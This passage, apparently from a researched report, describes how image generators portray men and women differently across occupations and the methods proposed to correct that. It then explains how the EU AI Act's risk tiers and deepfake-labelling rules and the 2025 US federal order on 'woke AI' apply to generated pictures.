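Smith and colleagues also warn that a model can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group worse. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strike a POSE*. They asked four generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, for pictures of "a man" and "a woman" working in each of 20 occupations. Each pair of pictures started from the same noise, so only the gender word could cause a difference. A language model then described the pictures without being told the gender.

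All four generators showed women doing the job less often than men, and posing or standing idle more often. Men were more likely to hold the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose or a judge's gavel. The gap in activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was usually wider for jobs that few women do. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator.

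A correction that only balances the numbers could therefore produce as many women firefighters as men, but show the men fighting the fire and the women smiling at the camera.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the generators settle the layout of a picture in the first 10–20% of the steps. Their remedy, Early Attribute Marginalization, averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman at the start:

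$$v_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{man}) + v(\text{woman})\big] & \text{for } i \le K \\ v(\text{requested gender}) & \text{for } i > K \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the model's prediction at step $i$, and $K$ is the step at which the program switches to the user's actual request. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, $K$ was step 10 of 28. Images of men and women then share a layout, so a male and a female firefighter are both likely to be shown fighting the fire.

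This reduced the overall gap in posture, activity and objects by 79–97% and took about 1.2 times the usual computation. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. But in this overall score, a woman posing in one picture and a man posing in another can cancel out. When the researchers added up the differences linked to the job regardless of direction, the reduction was 58–72%. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion almost eliminated the overall gap, but the sum of the differences rose to 129% of its original size because the method had reversed some stereotypes instead of removing them.

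The age gap shrank by only 29–40%, and differences in expression and clothing by 13–28%. The generators produce these details later, after the averaging has stopped.

### Who can apply a correction

Only OpenAI and Google can retrain or steer their closed image models. An outside researcher or a school can change the prompt but cannot add a fairness term to the noise estimate. Researchers tested the methods described here on models with public weights, and it is unclear how well they would work on GPT Image 2 or the current Gemini models.

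Anyone can add a correction to an open model, remove it, or download the original model without it. Most users would probably keep a correction that came with the model, since removing it takes effort, but someone who wants a racist picture would not. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also strengthen a stereotype if it is used to push the picture the other way.

### Which mix of people is right?

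All of these methods need a target, and Smith and colleagues found that researchers seldom defend the one they choose. *FairGen* (2025), which describes another steering method, explicitly leaves it to the method's users to define a fair distribution. The main options have very different results for images of a doctor and images of a terrorist.

| Target | "A doctor" | "A terrorist" |
|---|---|---|
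| Equal shares | Men and women, and all races, equally often | The same, so half of the terrorists are women |
| Real-world shares | The mix in one country's medical workforce | No agreed figures to follow |
| User's choice | Whatever mix the user sets | Possibly the stereotype |
| No face | Usually no use to someone who wants a doctor | A courtroom or a damaged building |

AlDahoul and colleagues call equal shares perhaps the most intuitive target, although their method allows others. Equal shares are a reasonable choice for pictures of doctors because they show every group in a respected job, and varied pictures lowered people's estimates of how many professionals are white or male. But equal shares of six races do not match any country, and the result depends on how the researchers define the races. If they split "Asian" into East, Southeast and South Asian, the share of Asian people in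 the pictures would grow.

Real-world shares were more popular than equal numbers in the survey by Sim and colleagues. Matching real-world shares gives viewers accurate information, but it also repeats past discrimination, and a service would have to decide which country's figures to use.

Friedrich and colleagues want users to choose the mix of people in generated images, and so regain some control from the few companies that build large models. They do not argue for any particular mix. A user could match national statistics, or draw attention to discrimination by deliberately showing more women than a profession has. Shen and colleagues also favour a flexible target, because ideas of fairness differ between situations. However, most people will never change a setting, so the provider's default will usually determine who appears.

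For "terrorist", SDXL-Inc's equal shares are an improvement on the original model's pictures, but they are also inaccurate, since most terrorists are men.

Bianchi and colleagues object to picturing such a trait at all, which supports leaving out the face. No published correction appears to do this. When a prompt uses a word such as "terrorist" or "criminal" without describing the person, a service could draw a scene with no suspect in it. This seems the best default for such words, because no mix of faces would be correct. A novelist who needs a villain could still get one by describing the character.

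## What European and American law requires

Neither European nor American law requires image generators to show an even mix of people. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires companies to mark generated images and professional users to label the deceptively realistic ones. Its requirements to check for bias apply to a short list of high-risk uses and start in December 2027. In the United States, a 2025 executive order discourages hidden adjustments to race and gender, but only in AI that federal agencies buy.

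### Four levels of risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by level of risk. A single system can fall into more than one level.

| Level | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell the system or use it for the banned purpose | February 2025, with two bans added on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk | The provider must manage risks, check for bias and allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
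| Transparency | Providers mark AI content, and users disclose some of it | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Few duties under the Act | – |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

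The same regulation banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Neither ban covers sexualised pictures of adult women who don't exist, so they don't address the skew that Ghosh and Caliskan found in pictures of Latin American women.

### The high-risk list

The AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, three of which matter here:

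- In law enforcement, it covers lie detectors and systems that assess the reliability of evidence, profile people during an investigation, or estimate who may commit a crime or become a victim.
- In justice, it covers systems that help a judicial authority to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case.
- In education, it covers admissions, the evaluation of learning, the choice of a pupil's level and the detection of cheating in tests.

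Image generation is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so an image generator is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of those uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that human review of the output does not change this classification. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people.

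The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Under the draft, such a system counts as high-risk if its provider markets it for every kind of use and does not clearly exclude the high-risk ones. The European Commission also warns that an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it gives one a new, high-risk purpose. A police force that adapted a chatbot for profiling could therefore become legally responsible for checking it for bias.

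### Marks and labels

Article 50 of the Act places one duty on providers of image generators and another on users who make deepfakes. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the images their generators produce, and those whose generators were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Users who make deepfakes got no such extension, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

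The second duty is on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system professionally, who must tell viewers when content is a deepfake. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act* gives the legal definition of a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The maker need not have intended to deceive anyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which covers an earlier draft of the Commission's guidance.

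It is less clear whether an invented face can resemble an "existing" person. SRD Rechtsanwälte, a German law firm, stresses that the resemblance must be significant, while Greenberg Traurig reports that the Commission interpreted "existing" broadly in its draft guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* calls the Commission's final approach strict. A lifelike picture of an invented burglar might or might not count as resembling an existing person. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

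### Five pictures under the Act

The answers in the table are for uses that take place in the EU. They are inferences from the Act and the Commission's guidance, because no court appears to have ruled on any of these uses.

| Use | High-risk? | Visible label? |
|---|---|---|
| Police picture of a suspect | Probably not by itself | Probably, unless the law-enforcement exception applies |
| Reconstruction shown to a judge | No if one side made it; possibly if the court ordered it | Probably if it looks real, with a possible exception for prosecutors |
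| Worksheet illustration | No | Not for a cartoon; possibly for a lifelike historical scene |
| News illustration | No | Yes for a realistic fake of a real person or event; unclear for an invented person |
| Stock image | No | The same test applies to its maker, but not to a buyer who only publishes it |

The Commission's draft does not discuss generated faces of suspects. It classifies software as high-risk profiling when the software uses witness descriptions and other personal data to single out potential suspects. ChatGPT does not pick anyone from a population when it turns a sketch into a portrait. Software that only generates a suspect's face is therefore probably not on the high-risk list, although software that police use to check whether a picture is fake already is. But the draft treats linked tools as a single system, so a generator connected to face-recognition software would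 probably be high-risk.

The picture is supposed to resemble a real man and looks like a photograph, so it probably counts as a deepfake. However, Article 50 exempts AI systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes. Police covered by this exemption could leave out the note that Goodyear attached to its pictures.

**A reconstruction for a judge.** According to a European Commission draft, tools used by the parties and their lawyers are not high-risk under the heading for justice, because the parties do not act for the court. A court-appointed expert may act for the court, so that expert's tool could be high-risk if it helps the judge interpret the facts. The draft also excludes police software that reconstructs crime scenes from photographs and measurements from the high-risk category. It does not address software that invents an attacker's face or expression.

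Prosecutors might also rely on the law-enforcement exception to the labelling rule, while a defence lawyer with a similar video would have to disclose that AI made it. A court's rules of evidence could still require both sides to disclose it.

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that grades a worksheet but not software that illustrates it. An AI-generated cartoon bear needs no visible label, though the generator must still add its hidden mark. A lifelike picture of a real battle might need a visible label. Greenberg Traurig reports that the draft guidance was particularly strict about labels when the audience includes children. A parent who uses AI to make a story at home is not a deployer and has no labelling duty.

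The Act exempts AI-written text from disclosure if someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility, but it does not exempt pictures. The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would fit the definition of a deepfake, since it showed a real arrest with invented tears. Calling it a meme would not remove the duty to disclose. That duty is weaker for satire and art but still applies, as the law firm Covington explains.

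The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also applies the rule to foreign organisations that post deepfakes on the open internet. An American news site might therefore have to label a deepfake picture for European readers.

Someone who generates stock images to sell is a deployer, but a library that only distributes them is not. Nor is a charity that buys a finished picture and had no control over how AI made it. The European Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps to get their labels to viewers, for instance through contracts with distributors, and it encourages distributors to preserve the marks. A charity may therefore have to label a realistic picture of a hungry child if it generates the picture itself, but not if it buys the finished picture.

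In all five cases, a stereotype does not affect whether the image needs a label. A labelled set of images of terrorists could show only Middle Eastern men and still comply with Article 50.

### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that treats the adjustment of race and gender in AI outputs as a threat to accuracy. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies. One example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name the model, but the example resembles the complaints about Gemini in 2024.

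The order does not regulate private use. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** when a user asks for factual information, the model must be truthful and give priority to historical accuracy.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

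The order defines a large language model as one that answers in natural language, so its main rule does not cover a pure image model such as Stable Diffusion. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), later issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, and told agencies to use it, "where practicable", when deciding what documentation to require for image tools.

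For language models, agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation such as a model card, user resources and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies have begun to apply it, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its contracts in May.

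### What this means for adjusted pictures

Suppose a federal agency buys a chatbot that also makes pictures. If an employee asks for a female engineer and gets one, the picture complies with the neutrality principle because the user asked for a woman. If the employee asks for "an engineer" and a hidden instruction adds a random race and gender, the agency could treat this as an ideological judgment. The vendor's best defence would be to make the instruction visible to users. A developer that retrained the model instead, as AlDahoul and colleagues did, would have no instruction to disclose, but it could publish the mix of races and genders it aimed for.

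A vendor's disclosure that its system varies people's race would not excuse a historically inaccurate image. A request for an image of the Founding Fathers has a factual answer, so the truth-seeking principle would still apply.

A model's default output faces less scrutiny if the developer has not adjusted it. If a model draws mostly male doctors because of its training data, the developer may not have intended that result. An agency could ask for bias tests that reveal the skew, but the neutrality principle targets intentional choices.

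### Discrimination law and the states

American anti-discrimination laws mostly concern how someone treats a person who wants a job, a home or a service, but the Fair Housing Act also forbids housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over property advertisements that showed almost only white people. An estate agent who advertises with AI-generated images of only white families could face a similar claim.

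Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include most public schools and many police forces. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination. They would probably fail to prove it against a school that used an image generator without knowing that it produced racial stereotypes by default.

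State AI laws do not fill this gap. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. An Illinois law that took effect the same month covers discriminatory effects, but only in employment decisions. It could apply if an employer used generated faces in recruitment, but not to a newspaper's picture of a burglar. Colorado's broader law, passed in 2024 and postponed in 2025, concerned important decisions such as hiring and lending, not illustrations.

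The White House has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, GovWin expected states to challenge that effort in court.

### Distortion or discrimination?

The case against adjustment is strongest when a request has a correct answer, as with Gemini's German soldiers. Developers who hide an adjustment also make a choice for users, who could ask for a range of people if they wanted one.

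This argument is weaker for a request such as "a doctor", because the request has no single correct answer and the model's default images do not reflect reality neutrally. SDXL, for example, drew a far smaller share of doctors as women than the real share in Britain, so adjusting towards the real share would make its pictures more accurate.

The EU's 2026 regulation permits developers outside the high-risk category to process sensitive data, such as people's race, in order to correct bias, but does not require them to look for it. The regulation describes correcting bias as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and people who consider image generators' unadjusted defaults discriminatory can cite this. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes education and the content of media and advertising.

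A default that always draws lawyers as white men may well be discriminatory in the everyday sense, but the legal case is stronger when the service works worse for an identifiable user. The Scottish girl who asked for a girl with brown skin never got one, while a classmate who asked for a white girl probably would have. Fixing that failure should satisfy both camps, because the tool would then produce what the user asked for.

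### One product for both markets

A company could probably sell the same generator in the EU and to American agencies if the generator put hidden marks in its images, followed explicit descriptions and respected historical facts, and if the company published any rule for varying people's appearance when the prompt doesn't specify it. European law does not require such a rule for ordinary illustrations, and the American order does not rule out one that users can see. The hidden marks should cause no conflict in the United States either, since California has passed a similar requirement for large providers.

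High-risk products could be more difficult. From December 2027, a European provider of such a product must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An American agency may ask the same company which changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. The request does not ban those changes, but a vendor might fear losing the contract because of its answer.

Whether European and American requirements conflict depends largely on what the company corrects. If a tool for European police failed to give Black suspects lineup fillers of the same ethnicity, fixing that would make it more accurate, and an American agency would have little reason to object. A fixed quota for every picture of a judge would be easier to attack as ideological. The company could also sell two versions with different settings. The conflict may not last long in any case, because Vought's guidance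 expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after the European duties begin, unless the budget office extends it.
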